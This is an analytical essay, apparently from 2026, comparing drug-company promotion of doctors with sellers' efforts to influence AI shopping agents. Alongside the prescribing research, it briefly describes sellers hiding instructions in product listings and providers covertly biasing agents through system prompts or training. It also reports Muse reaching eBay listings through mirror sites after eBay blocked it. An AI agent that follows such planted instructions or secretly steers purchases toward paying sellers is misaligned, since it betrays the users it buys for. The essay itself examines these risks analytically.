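# Marketing to AI Purchasing Agents: What the Evidence on Drug Sales Representatives Predicts

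## How a choice is delegated, and how sellers reach the chooser

Marketing to AI purchasing agents means trying to get software that shops for people to choose a seller's products. An AI purchasing agent is a language model with tools that searches for products, compares them, and recommends or buys one for its user. These agents reached a mass public only in the autumn of 2026, so research on how sellers influence them is recent. Drug companies have promoted medicines to doctors for decades, and a much older body of research measures how that promotion affects prescriptions. The arrangement is similar because doctors choose medicines that other people take and pay for.

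Several drugs can treat high blood pressure, but most require a prescription and the patient cannot judge between them, so a doctor chooses one. The patient experiences the drug's benefits and side effects, and pays for it directly or through an insurer. Here the patient is the principal, the person for whom someone else makes a choice and who bears its result. The doctor is the intermediary, who chooses or recommends for the principal. The manufacturer is the seller, and it has more to gain from persuading the doctor than from persuading almost anyone else.

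Suppose a user asks an AI agent to buy wireless headphones for under $150, and the agent reads listings from a dozen shops and orders a pair. The user is the principal and the agent is the intermediary. The company that builds or runs the agent, its provider, can take money from sellers. A doctor personally benefits from a free lunch, but an AI agent has no use for gifts, so any payment goes to the provider.

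*The Coasean Singularity?*, an economic analysis of AI agents in markets by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, gives three reasons people delegate choices: the intermediary's time costs less than the principal's, the intermediary is better at the task, or the principal would rather stay anonymous. The paper adds that nobody enjoys watching an agent compile price lists for gas grills. People want the grill, and they may accept a slightly worse one to avoid the search. This is reasonable, but it gives sellers an opportunity to influence the choice, because a principal who delegates to save effort is unlikely to redo the comparison as a check. The principal needs, but can seldom observe, the integrity of delegated choice, which is the degree to which the intermediary's choice follows the principal's interests and instructions rather than the seller's.

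### Detailing

The drug industry reaches the intermediary in person mainly through detailing, in which company sales representatives visit prescribers to promote particular drugs. A representative talks for a few minutes about one or two products, leaves printed material and often free samples, and may also bring lunch for the staff. A visit therefore delivers both an inducement (anything of value that may affect the intermediary's choice) and facts that the company has selected. Doctors often say they want only the facts. Because the inducement and the facts arrive together, researchers have trouble telling which of them caused a rise in prescriptions after a visit.

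### The steps of an AI purchase

An AI purchase begins with the user's request, which usually leaves a good deal out. A user asking for headphones, for example, may say only what they are for and how much to spend. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish cases where the user cannot fully state a preference from cases where the agent misreads what the user did state. Shoppers write more to an AI system than to a search engine, with prompts averaging 91 words against 3.2 for a Google search, according to Fredrik Kridahl, founder of an AI search consultancy, whom Weinbren quotes in *The next customer brands need to win over isn't human* (2026). These longer requests still have gaps, and good agents ask about them. Sellers can influence this step mainly through ordinary advertising that leads the user to name a brand in the request.

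The agent then turns the request into queries for a search engine, a shopping index or a shop's own search box. Sellers can influence this step by making their pages rank well, buying placement where the search service sells it, or blocking the agent. But after eBay began blocking some agents in November 2026, Meta's agent Muse sometimes sent users to outside sites that mirrored eBay listings, as Apetrei notes in *eBay restricts third-party AI agents, including Meta's Muse* (2026).

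The search tools then return their results as text, which enters the model's context, all the input available to the model when it produces its next output. For headphones, the results are titles, prices, specifications, ratings and descriptions. Sellers write much of this text. The agent cannot try the headphones on, so it relies mostly on the listing, while the seller knows things about the product that the listing omits. This is called information asymmetry. The seller can choose which facts to include, how to phrase them, and whether to add a cue, a short claim such as "best-selling". Because seller text sits in the same context as the user's instructions, a dishonest seller can also hide instructions in a product page and hope that the model follows them.

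In the comparison step, the model compares the candidates with the request and ranks them. Sellers don't take part directly, but their text is already in the model's context. The provider controls the agent's standing instructions, its training and sometimes the order in which it receives products. A provider that takes money from sellers could use any of these to favor them.

Last, the agent either recommends a product and leaves the decision to the user, or checks out itself. Some agents check out through a commerce protocol, a common format through which the shop hands the agent its checkout. Others fill in forms and click buttons on the shop's own web pages, where they are also shown any extended warranty or add-on the shop offers. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), which tracks orders across the fraud-prevention company's own network of merchants, reports that the second method accounted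 for 80% of agent orders in the week of November 23, 2026, up from 15% in early September. The checkout is also a natural place to charge sellers. Landymore's *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (2026) reports that Meta offers Muse free to users and hopes to cover its running costs from transaction fees. OpenAI's Wallet, which connects agents to payment cards, gives users some protection at this step by letting them limit what the agent may pay, but the limit doesn't improve the agent's choice.

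### A model of the choice

A small formula helps to keep the seller's methods apart. Suppose the intermediary gives each option a score and picks the highest:

s = û + w·m

Here û is the intermediary's estimate of the option's worth to the principal after subtracting its price, m is any payment that comes with choosing it, and w is the weight on that payment. If w is 0, payments have no effect, and if w is 1, a dollar to the doctor or the provider counts as much as a dollar of benefit to the principal. The estimate û may differ from the option's true worth. The principal's loss is the true worth of the best option minus that of the chosen one.

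If headphones A are worth 20 to the user and headphones B are worth 26, an agent with accurate estimates and no payments picks B, and the loss is zero. If the seller of A pays 10 and the agent's weight on payments, w, is 0.7, A scores 20 + 0.7 × 10 = 27. The agent picks A, and the user loses 6. The same loss can occur when sellers obey a law against such payments. If the seller of A rewrites its listing and the agent then overestimates A by 7, A again scores 27 and the user again loses 6. A ban on payments doesn't prevent this, and if rewriting the listing costs less than 10, the seller has no reason to pay the agent even when payments are legal.

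Small influences are hard to judge in the same example. A trails by 6. At w = 0.7, a payment below about 8.57 doesn't change the choice, but with a payment just above that, A wins and the user loses the full 6. The effects of payment and wording also add up. A payment of 5 raises A's score by 3.5, and an overestimate from the wording raises it by 3. Neither is enough alone, but together they bring A to 26.5 and it wins. A regulator who tested the payment and the wording separately would find both harmless.

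Sellers can also lower the agent's estimate of B, or keep the agent from retrieving B, in which case B gets no score. A then wins with an accurate score of 20, but the loss is still 6 compared with the best product on the market.

Steering is a shift in the intermediary's choice, among the same products, toward one that pays someone other than the buyer. A poor purchase is weak evidence of steering, because an agent may choose a worse product after misreading the request, even if no seller influenced it. To show steering, a researcher has to change the payment, keep the products the same, and see whether the choice changes.

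The model is crude. Doctors do not add up scores, and a language model need not compute anything like this sum. The two terms are also not always independent. A doctor who enjoys a representative's company may come to believe that the drug is better, so that a payment affects the choice by raising û. But we can still use the formula to ask whether a proposed safeguard changes w, m, û or the set of options.

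### Agent shopping in December 2026

AI agents now buy things for the public, but they don't make many purchases yet. Muse, which Meta introduced in September 2026, places over half of the agent orders on Forter's network. The order averages below cover September through November.

| Agent | Share of agent orders, Nov 23–29, 2026 | Average order | Checkout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse (Meta) | 53% | $229 | Store pages |
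| Grok (xAI) | 19% | $283 | Store pages |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 18% | $238 | Protocol |
| Instinct | 6% | $230 | Store pages |
| ChatGPT Agent (OpenAI) | 2% | $235 | Store pages |
| Google | 2% | $116 | Protocol |

Forter sells services to merchants who deal with agents, and its merchants may not be typical, so the ranking is more useful than any total derived from it. The growth figures need similar care because they start from almost nothing. *Ecommerce confronts AI shopping agents ahead of holiday season* (Angelo, 2026) reports that Forter counted 197 times as many agent orders in the 2026 Thanksgiving week as in the 2025 peak season, and that Cheq, a security company that verifies shopping agents, recorded a hundredfold rise in agent traffic over 45 days.

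Two estimates put the share of purchases made by agents well below 1%. The payment processor Stripe recorded $20 million in agent orders between Black Friday and Cyber Monday in 2025, Landymore reports, or about 0.05% of its $40 billion in total payments over those days. The consultancy Bain puts the worldwide share higher, at 0.4% of e-commerce transactions and 0.2% of their value, in research that CNBC cited and that Slashdot's *Will AI Bots Ever Catch on for Online Shopping?* (2026) excerpts. The sources disagree on whether agents make large purchases. Bain's percentages imply that the average agent order is about half the size of an ordinary one, while Forter reports that agents spent $218 per order over the holiday peak, compared with $98 for direct purchases.

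Many more people take an AI system's advice and then buy for themselves. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026), based on visits to US retail sites, shows traffic from AI services up 91% in a year. Those visits were 72% more likely than others to end in a purchase, compared with 17% a year earlier. Adobe counts people who clicked a link, so these figures don't measure orders by agents. They are still relevant because an intermediary that only recommends can steer what people buy. EMARKETER's *Retail's AI reckoning* (2026) forecasts that "AI-driven commerce" will grow from roughly 3% of US online sales in 2026 to 15% by 2030, evidently using a similarly broad measure.

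Lack of trust is one reason people don't hand over the whole purchase. Wahba reports in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (2026) that 54% of adults have used AI for some shopping task, but 23% trust it to handle a transaction. Their caution seems sensible. Visa gave 22 models 15 shopping tasks each, involving a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, and only 57% of the runs produced a suitable purchase or suggestion. Some agents never asked basic questions, such as whether the television had to work with a games console. According to CNBC's account of the study, the agent bought something that did not meet the customer's requirements in more than half of the failed runs, or over a fifth of all runs. Visa has a commercial interest in agent payments, so it presumably had little wish to make agents look bad. These results suggest that an agent's choice is often wrong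 even before any seller tries to influence it.

Retailers also limit what agents can buy. Amazon keeps outside agents off its site. It blocked Muse in September, citing security, privacy and transparency (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*), and stopped xAI's Grok from placing orders a month later. It has been suing the AI company Perplexity over its Comet shopping agent since November 2025. eBay's user agreement prohibits agents that order without human review. Kohl's and United Airlines restrict agents, while Coach and Gap let them browse but not check out. Target sometimes blocks them by accident. Walmart, however, advertises Muse as a way to find its Black Friday deals, and Shopify, whose software runs many smaller online shops, welcomed Muse in the same week that Amazon banned it (Goswami, 2026, *Retailers are picking sides on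 AI shopping agents*). In the widest count, Human Forward tested 200 websites and found that about half of the large retailers and popular brands did not let an AI assistant complete a purchase, according to a Chinese report relaying the technology site The Next Web (凤凰网, 2026, *美国AI代理购物迎来“黑五”大考*).

This means the best headphones may be sold by a shop the agent cannot access. It also gives large retailers bargaining power. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects to work with outside agents eventually, provided there is the right "value exchange" between agents and retailers. Amazon also has its own shopping assistant, which makes the assistant's provider and the seller the same company. The consultancy Kearney says this assistant supported $12 billion in additional sales in 2025.

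It is much harder to establish how much companies spend to become the agent's choice. No official or independent body appears to have published a total, and companies rarely disclose what they spend. In March 2026, the British department store John Lewis announced what it called a significant investment in AI-powered shopping, to get its products onto platforms such as ChatGPT and Gemini, but it gave no figure. Weinbren also cites a survey by the accounting firm EY in which 47% of consumer products executives said that the ability to influence AI recommendations will be essential to staying competitive over the next five years, but only 20% thought they could do it now. Some of this work is harmless, such as publishing accurate specifications and stock levels in a form that software can read. Kridahl, whose consultancy sells advice on the subject, is optimistic about the outcome and says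 that AI "cares about the facts" and ignores a company's size. If so, û would stay close to true worth and sellers could gain only by making better headphones. But sellers write most of the facts in a listing and choose which ones to leave out.

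## What gifts, meals and fees do to prescribing

Makers of drugs and medical devices give US doctors more than $2 billion a year in personal payments, on top of research funding, according to *Pharmaceutical industry payments and delivery of non-recommended and low value cancer drugs* (Mitchell, Dusetzina and colleagues, 2023). Most of these payments are inexpensive meals, but speaking and consulting fees to a small number of doctors account for most of the money. Both meals and fees increase prescriptions of the paying company's drugs. The size of the effect is much less certain, because companies choose which doctors to pay, and a simple comparison of paid and unpaid doctors can exaggerate it more than tenfold.

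### How a gift works on a doctor

Sales representatives need time with doctors, and they usually get it by bringing lunch. *Draining and Constraining Agency*, a book chapter that draws on the memoirs of former representatives, describes how they feed the receptionists and nurses, who then let them in. Free samples also help them get access. *Following the Script* (Fugh-Berman and Ahari, 2007) reports that even doctors who refuse to see representatives usually want samples, and that a patient who starts on a sample almost always gets a prescription for the same drug. Fugh-Berman is a physician who studies drug marketing, and Ahari is a former representative.

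People who accept a gift also tend to feel that they owe something in return, even when nobody has asked for anything specific. Michael Oldani, a drug representative who later became an anthropologist, easily met a sales quota for an antibiotic at one hospital by handing out cards worth ten free cups of good coffee from the hospital's coffee cart. The antibiotic's name was on the back, and tired doctors took the cards as a kindness. *Marketing and Distribution System Foster Misuse of Antibiotics in the Community*, a study of the Indian drug trade, quotes a wholesaler who said that no doctor changes brands out of courtesy, so "some obligation has to be there".

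The gift has to be small enough for the doctor to accept it without feeling bought. Oldani calls such gifts "bribes that aren't considered bribes". A connection with medicine helps by giving the doctor a respectable reason to say yes. A lunch comes with a talk about a new drug, and a sample goes to a patient who may be short of money. Doctors who prescribe a lot get better gifts, such as silk ties and golf bags.

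A drug company doesn't need an explicit bargain with a doctor, because it can see whether the doctor prescribes more of its drugs after a gift. Data firms buy prescription records from pharmacies and sell them to drug companies, which match them to individual doctors. In the mid-2000s the largest of these firms had records of about 70% of the prescriptions filled at US community pharmacies. *Draining and Constraining Agency* recounts a meeting with a former drug company employee who was responsible for just over a dozen specialists and had a budget for research grants. Whenever one of them prescribed less than he wanted, he visited and offered a grant of $10,000 or $20,000, and the prescriptions followed. A grant used like this is hard to tell from a kickback, which is a payment to an intermediary in return for business that someone else pays for.

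These accounts come from people who left the industry, some of them angry with it, and mostly describe practices from the 1980s to the early 2000s. They are good evidence of what representatives were trying to do, but measuring whether it worked requires data on many doctors.

### What the reviews found

Four systematic reviews of that research reached similar conclusions. Fickweiler, Fickweiler and Urbach (2017), in *Interactions between physicians and the pharmaceutical industry generally and sales representatives specifically*, reviewed 49 studies from around the world and concluded that contact with representatives and acceptance of their gifts affect what doctors prescribe. This review is the weakest of the four because most of its studies were surveys taken at a single time, and many only asked doctors what they thought of representatives.

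In *Association between physicians' interaction with pharmaceutical companies and their clinical practices*, Brax, Fadlallah and colleagues (2017) reviewed 19 studies of practicing doctors, excluding trainees. In 15 of them, doctors with more exposure to promotion consistently prescribed more of the promoted drug, prescribed less well or incurred higher costs. The other four had mixed results. Combining the six studies that could be pooled gave an odds ratio of 2.52 (95% confidence interval 1.82 to 3.50). An odds ratio compares the odds of an event in two groups. If 20% of unexposed doctors prescribe a drug, their odds are 1 to 4, or 0.25. Multiplying by 2.52 gives odds of 0.63 for exposed doctors, so about 39% of them prescribe it.

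The next review, *Are financial payments from the pharmaceutical industry associated with physician prescribing?* (Mitchell, Trivedi and colleagues, 2021), covered only payments. It found 36 studies containing 101 analyses, and in 89 of the analyses paid doctors prescribed more. Every study found this association in at least one analysis. All 25 studies that tested for a dose-response relationship, meaning that larger or more frequent payments go with more prescribing, found one. Mitchell and colleagues took this as a sign that the payments cause the increase in prescribing, although they judged 21 of the 36 studies to have a serious risk of bias.

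The most recent review, *Associations between pharmaceutical industry interactions with physicians and chronic nonmalignant pain management* (Gharbia, Iladiva and colleagues, 2026), covers ten US studies of painkillers, mainly opioids, with 44 comparisons. In 38 of them, doctors who took payments prescribed more or had higher prescription costs. The other six tested restrictions on marketing, and in those prescribing fell. Combining two studies of spending linked payments to an average of $4,785 more in opioid prescriptions per doctor per year, but the two results differed so widely that the average is of little use as a forecast.

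This agreement is weaker evidence that payments change prescribing than it seems. If companies mostly pay doctors who already like their drugs, paid doctors will prescribe more of those drugs than unpaid doctors do, even if the payments have no effect. Reviewing more studies that make the same comparison doesn't remove this bias.

### Comparing paid and unpaid doctors

Much larger comparisons became possible in 2013, when a US law began to require drug and device makers to report their payments to doctors. Researchers can match these reports by name to prescriptions under Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people. Perlis and Perlis (2016), in *Physician Payments from Industry Are Associated with Greater Medicare Part D Prescribing*, did this for 725,169 doctors and found that 47.1% had received payments in the second half of 2013. The median recipient got $138 and the average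 was $1,750, since a few received a great deal. Within each of 12 specialties, Perlis and Perlis compared the highest-paid fifth of recipients with doctors who got nothing. The highest-paid group's prescriptions cost more per patient in every specialty, by $27 in general surgery and by $2,931 in neurology.

The same pattern appears with meals alone. DeJong and colleagues (2016), whose work Fickweiler and colleagues summarize, examined 279,669 doctors who prescribed common drugs for cholesterol, blood pressure and depression. Those who had accepted a company meal prescribed brand-name drugs at a higher rate.

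Some of these drugs are very poor value. Vimovo is a single pill that combines naproxen, a cheap painkiller, with esomeprazole, which protects the stomach. Sixty tablets had a list price of $2,259, while the two ingredients bought separately cost about $231. Sharma, Vadhariya and colleagues (2018), in *Association between industry payments and prescribing costly medications*, found that doctors who had received a payment from Vimovo's maker had about six times the odds of prescribing it. For doctors who had received a payment from any drug company, the odds were only 1.45 times as high. A general taste for new medicines and company lunches can't explain this difference, because doctors with that taste would accept them from every company. But the maker may have sought out doctors who already prescribed Vimovo. The data included only 787 Vimovo prescribers, few enough for a sales force to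 know by name.

### Why these comparisons mislead

Companies seek out doctors who already prescribe. Ahari and other representatives worked from lists that ranked doctors from one to ten by the number of prescriptions they wrote. Representatives gave the tens attention and presents and ignored the doctors at the bottom. In Perlis and Perlis's data, the fifth of doctors whom companies paid most had an average of 316 Medicare patients each, compared with 199 for everyone else. So prescribing leads to lunches as well as the other way around. A dose-response relationship does not prove that lunches increase prescribing, because representatives who visit their best customers most often would produce one even if the lunches had no effect.

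Inoue, Tsugawa and colleagues (2021), in *Association between industry payments and prescriptions of long-acting insulin*, studied doctors who had received a payment for insulin in 2016, almost always a meal worth about $15. They matched each one with an unpaid doctor of the same sex, specialty, experience and type of medical school. In 2017, the paid doctors' patients filled 134.5 insulin prescriptions per doctor, compared with 76.8 for the unpaid doctors, a gap of 57.8. But the matching did not account for how many diabetics each doctor treated. When the researchers used the full sample and adjusted for all the diabetes prescriptions a doctor had written in 2016, the gap fell to 3.9. From 2016 to 2017, paid doctors' insulin prescriptions rose by 4.4 and unpaid doctors' by 2.0, a difference of 2.4.

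More than nine tenths of the original gap therefore probably reflects which doctors the companies chose to pay. But the smaller figures may understate the effect of the payments, because many of these doctors had presumably been eating company lunches for years before 2016. Any effect of those lunches was already in the 2016 prescriptions, so the adjustment removed it.

### Following the same doctors over time

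A better design compares doctors with themselves. Agha and Zeltzer (2019), in *Drug Diffusion Through Peer Networks*, followed heart specialists and primary care doctors from 2014 to 2016, when three new blood thinners, Eliquis, Pradaxa and Xarelto, were competing with warfarin, a much older and cheaper drug. For each doctor, drug and quarter they counted the Medicare patients who filled a prescription. In simplified form, their model is:

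Y = a + b + δP + ηQ + trend + error

Y is the number of patients. The term a is a constant for each pair of doctor and drug, and b captures anything that affects all doctors of the same specialty in a given quarter, such as a new clinical trial. P is the number of quarters so far in which the doctor has received a payment for the drug, and Q counts the payments to the doctor's colleagues. The model estimates δ, the effect of one more payment to the doctor, and η, the effect of one more payment to a colleague. Because a absorbs any lasting preference a doctor has for Xarelto, a company can't inflate δ just by paying the doctors who already favor the drug.

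Agha and Zeltzer obtained these estimates from a 40% sample of Medicare patients:

| Event | Typical value to the doctor | Extra patients per quarter | Rise in prescriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter with a meal | $13 | 0.06 | 5% |
| Quarter with a speaking or consulting fee | over $2,000 | 0.37 | 6% |
| Fee to a colleague | nothing | 0.02 | 1.8% |

A 5 percent effect is much smaller than an odds ratio of 2.52 suggests, but it is still very profitable. The sample covers fewer than one in five of the patients who take these drugs, so 0.06 extra patients in the sample corresponds to about 0.32 in all. At roughly $800 of revenue per patient per quarter, a visit on which the company spent about $30 on food brings in about $260 a quarter. The company also has to pay the representative, which costs far more than the food.

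One remaining weakness is that paid doctors were already prescribing more of the drug each quarter before their first payment. Agha and Zeltzer subtracted a straight-line continuation of this trend and found that growth sped up after the payment. That adjustment is reasonable, but if a representative learned that a doctor was about to switch many patients to Eliquis and brought lunch that week, the method would count the switch as an effect of the lunch. Evidence from Carey and colleagues supports the result. They used a similar design on other payments and arrived at 4% per payment, which Agha and Zeltzer cite as close to their own figure for meals.

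Avoiding this problem entirely requires payments that vary for reasons unrelated to the doctor's plans. Grennan, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch?*, found such variation in the conflict-of-interest rules of academic medical centers. When one of these centers restricts payments, the effects spill over to doctors elsewhere to differing degrees. Some of them then receive fewer payments than similar doctors, for reasons unrelated to their own taste for the drug. The researchers used this method to study a class of heart drugs and also found that companies aim their payments at the doctors who respond most strongly.

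Grennan and colleagues found much larger effects. Agha and Zeltzer report that an earlier version of that work put the rise in statin prescriptions at 73%. The two results are closer than they look, because the 73% is the effect of a whole relationship with a company, while the 5% is the effect of one more quarter with a meal. If the 5% compounded, 11 such quarters would raise prescribing by 71%. Most doctors get meals in fewer quarters, though. The average recipient of meals for a blood thinner got them in four of the 12 quarters, which would raise prescribing by about 22%. The studies also cover different drugs, and their estimates apply to different doctors. I think the most defensible reading of the two together is an effect of around 5% per payment that builds up with repetition, but the total for a long relationship could lie anywhere between these figures.

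### Colleagues who received nothing

The fees in the table look like a bad investment, because a fee costs about 150 times as much as a lunch but brings in only about six times as many patients. The last row of the table may explain why companies pay them anyway.

Agha and Zeltzer counted two doctors as colleagues if they had shared at least 11 Medicare patients in 2013. Doctors who receive fees have more than 60 such colleagues on average, and four out of five of these paid doctors are heart specialists. Each fee led each colleague to prescribe the drug to 0.02 more patients on average, so 60 colleagues add 1.2 patients, about three times as many as the paid doctor adds directly. The effect was stronger between doctors who shared more patients, and it also reached colleagues in other practices. One likely explanation is that a specialist starts a patient on Xarelto, and the family doctor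 sees this and renews the prescription, perhaps for years. Representatives knew about this influence long before economists measured it. Fugh-Berman and Ahari explain that companies courted specialists who wrote few prescriptions themselves because primary care doctors kept those prescriptions going.

The colleagues also provide some of the cleanest evidence that payments have a causal effect, because no company chose them or timed a visit to suit their plans. A television campaign, a local conference or something else could still have raised prescriptions for everyone in the area at the same time. Agha and Zeltzer therefore compared doctors within the same region and quarter, and still found the effect.

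Agha and Zeltzer estimate that payments of all kinds raised prescriptions of the three drugs by 23% over three years and increased the US market for them from $6.2 billion to $7.6 billion. The reported payments came to $103 million. Lunches account for much of the increase because so many doctors received them, and about a quarter of it came through colleagues. In a summary for VoxEU, Agha and Zeltzer point out that a hospital's gift ban only partly protects its doctors, because those doctors still work with others elsewhere who accept gifts.

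### Cost and harm to patients

Most of this evidence concerns money. The new blood thinners cost more than $500 a month, many times the price of warfarin, and patients and insurers paid the difference. A patient who takes a needlessly expensive drug that works is worse off financially but no sicker. Researchers have done much less work on whether payments also harm patients' health. None of the 19 studies that Brax and colleagues reviewed measured what happened to patients.

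Mitchell and colleagues checked whether Medicare patients with cancer were more likely to receive treatments that guidelines discourage, or that cost more without working better, when their oncologist had taken money from the manufacturer during the previous year. The first treatment was denosumab, a bone-strengthening drug, given to men whose prostate cancer still responded to hormone treatment. Nobody had tested it in such patients, and two large trials of a similar drug had shown no benefit. The second was a group of drugs that stimulate white blood cells, given to prevent infection during chemotherapy that seldom causes it. The third was nab-paclitaxel, an expensive form of the chemotherapy drug paclitaxel that works no better than the ordinary form in breast or lung cancer. The fourth was brand-name cancer drugs that had a cheaper equivalent.

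The payments were small again, with medians from $60 to $156 over the year. Mitchell and colleagues first compared the patients of paid and unpaid oncologists. They then compared patients of the same oncologist by whether the oncologist had recently been paid when they were diagnosed. Differences are in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in the last column.

| Treatment | Patients treated, oncologist unpaid | Patients treated, oncologist paid | Difference, adjusted for patients | Difference within the same oncologist |
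|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denosumab | 31.4% | 49.5% | +17.5 | +7.4 (2.5 to 12.2) |
| White-cell stimulants | 26.6% | 32.1% | +5.8 | +0.4 (−0.3 to 1.1) |
| Nab-paclitaxel | 7.3% | 15.1% | +7.6 | +1.7 (0.9 to 2.5) |
| Brand-name drugs | 88.3% | 83.5% | −4.6 | +1.2 (−6.0 to 8.5) |

The estimates in the last column are the most trustworthy, and they are mixed. The result for white-cell stimulants is negative, and with 271,485 patients, an effect above about one percentage point is unlikely. The estimate for brand-name drugs is too imprecise to be useful. The effect for nab-paclitaxel is small and mainly a matter of cost. Denosumab is the only clear case in which payments were associated with more use of a treatment that guidelines discourage. If the payments caused the difference, about 220 of the 2,962 men whose oncologists were paid received the drug because of them. But most oncologists in that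 group had only one such patient and so could not be compared with themselves, which means the estimate depends on a minority of the doctors.

Painkillers may be the more serious case because they carry risks of dependence and overdose. However, in most of the studies in Gharbia and colleagues' review, researchers could not identify which patients had chronic pain, and they measured prescriptions, doses and spending. Company lunches could plausibly lead to overdoses, but the review did not establish that they do.

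### The case for promotion

Defenders of these payments make the serious argument that doctors are busy and slow to change, and that many patients who would benefit from a drug never get it. If too few patients are on a good drug, anything that raises prescriptions helps, even if a free meal was part of the reason. The new blood thinners are a fair example because they prevent strokes at least as well as warfarin, interact with fewer other medicines and don't require regular blood tests.

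Grennan and colleagues add an economic version of this. A company with a patent charges far more for a pill than it costs to make, and the high price keeps some patients off a drug that would be worth more to them than its cost of production. In their model of the market for heart drugs, high prices hold prescribing below the best level, and payments to doctors move it back toward that level. I find this convincing about the number of prescriptions, but that is only part of what matters to patients and insurers. They pay the high price on every additional prescription, and someone has to pay for the promotion.

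The argument also requires that the additional prescriptions go to the right patients. Agha and Zeltzer checked this for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes and is a common reason to prescribe a blood thinner. Payments raised prescriptions both for patients who should have had the drugs and for patients with a medical reason to avoid them. Neither the paid doctors nor their colleagues followed the guidelines more closely afterward. This is what one would expect if companies pick doctors by how much they respond to payments. Fugh-Berman and Ahari make a similar point about detailing in general, arguing that an educational service would visit every doctor, including those who hardly affect sales.

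Whether promotion does good therefore depends on the drug. It can help when a drug is badly underused and safe for nearly everyone, but it is much harder to defend for denosumab in men for whom the drug has no established use.

### What doctors believe about themselves

Many doctors believe that gifts and sales representatives do not influence their own prescribing. In 1999 Steinman and colleagues surveyed 105 internal medicine trainees at a US university (summarized by Fickweiler and colleagues). Of these, 61% believed they were not influenced, but only 16% believed the same of other doctors. Those other doctors included their fellow trainees, so many respondents must have misjudged either themselves or their colleagues.

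Hodges surveyed 105 trainee psychiatrists in Canada in the 1990s and found that those who had received more money and promotional items were more likely to believe that representatives did not affect them. *Draining and Constraining Agency* connects this with cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's own principles, because doctors who have accepted more have more to deny. Doctors who already feel immune could also accept more because they see no reason to refuse. However, in a survey of 81 doctors at an Indian hospital, 62% thought that representatives did affect their prescribing, as did nearly half of 90 Ethiopian doctors in another survey.

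Surveys can't show whether doctors are right to believe that gifts don't influence them, but Orlowski and Wateska (1992) compared doctors' beliefs with their behavior. Ten doctors from one large hospital attended each of two symposia at attractive resorts, each about a different company's drug. The sponsor paid all expenses for each doctor and a companion. According to Brax and colleagues, Orlowski and Wateska tracked use of the two drugs for about 22 months before the trips and 17 months after, and compared it with use at other large hospitals. Prescriptions of both drugs rose significantly after the trips, although most of the doctors had believed that such a trip would make no difference to them. The study is small, and a resort trip is a much bigger inducement than a meal, but few other studies compare what doctors expected of themselves with what they then did.

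Drawing on psychological experiments, Jason Dana and George Loewenstein argued in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 2003 that people with a stake in a conclusion look for evidence that favors it and give that evidence more weight, without intending to or noticing. People show this bias even when they want to be impartial and experimenters have warned them about it. If they are right, doctors who deny being influenced are usually sincere, because they remember weighing the evidence but cannot tell that a free lunch affected their judgment.

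In the formula from the previous section, the payment then raises û, the doctor's estimate of the drug, as well as or instead of adding w·m. This would help explain why such small sums work. A $13 lunch by itself could tip the choice only between two drugs that a doctor considered almost equal, but a slightly higher estimate of the drug can affect the choice for every patient who might take it. Agha and Zeltzer think the influence of meals may come largely from the conversation that goes with them.

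### What this predicts for any paid intermediary

An intermediary who takes money from a seller is likely to choose that seller's products somewhat more often, even when the payment is trivial compared with what the principal has at stake. Each payment will probably have an effect too small to detect in a single choice, and repeated payments will have a larger one. Intermediaries who copy the paid one's choices will also shift toward that seller's products, even though no seller has paid them.

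Unlike the prediction for meals, the prediction for fees doesn't depend on human gratitude. A doctor who earns tens of thousands of dollars from a company has a business reason to keep it happy, and so does any firm whose income depends on which product its customers buy. The prediction for fees should therefore hold for a broker or a software provider as much as for a cardiologist.

Asking intermediaries whether payments influence them is a poor way to find out. The doctors in these surveys answered honestly, but many of their answers were probably wrong. Medical researchers had to look for natural experiments in hospital rules and referral networks because they could hardly pay thousands of doctors at random. An experimenter who can vary the payment directly doesn't need natural experiments.

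## Payments that reach an AI agent's recommendation

A seller that wants to buy an AI agent's recommendation can pay the agent's provider, the shopping platform that lists the products, or the operator of an outside tool the agent uses. In late 2026, sellers pay all three. Experiments show that a model will often favor a sponsor when its instructions suggest doing so, but there is much less evidence that the shopping agents people use have such instructions.

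### Payments to the provider

The simplest way for a provider to favor a paying seller is to add a sentence to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's request. The provider can also move the seller's products up the product list before the model receives it, or train the model on examples in which those products are recommended. Adding a sentence takes effect at once, but anyone with access to the prompt can read it. Training costs more but adds nothing to the prompt that would reveal the preference.

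OpenAI says that it does none of this for advertisers in ChatGPT, the best-documented case. It began selling ads there in February 2026, and by October more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and the ads were available in 89 countries (OpenAI, 2026, *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*). At the end of August, ad sales were running at $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). A language model reads the conversation to work out what the user may want to buy, and advertisers compete in an auction (Osmundson, 2026, *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*). This system runs separately from the one that writes the answer. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) gives a practical reason: a fault in the ad system can't hold up a reply. An outside audit by Lurie and colleagues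 found that ChatGPT shows ads below the answer and separate from its text (cited in Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026, *Ads for Agents*).

If the separation holds, these ads are ordinary advertising. They try to persuade the user, who can see and ignore them, and they don't change the model's answer. Advertisers can also check whether the ads work, much as drug companies check prescription records, because OpenAI has been expanding its tools for measuring an ad's effect (*Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026)). But when an agent shops and pays by itself, an ad below the answer is useless because nobody sees it. A seller that wants those orders has to influence what the model chooses.

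Other providers sell ads too. Microsoft has them in Copilot, and Google shows them in AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results.

Merchant fees, like those that Meta hopes will pay for Muse, are the other documented source of income. Even if every shop pays the same rate, a percentage fee earns the provider more on expensive products. At 3%, the provider would earn $4.20 on a $140 pair of headphones and $2.70 on a $90 pair, without any seller asking for special treatment. It would earn nothing from a shop that refused to pay. There appears to be no published test of whether Muse or any other agent favors purchases that earn its provider more.

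### Payments to shopping platforms

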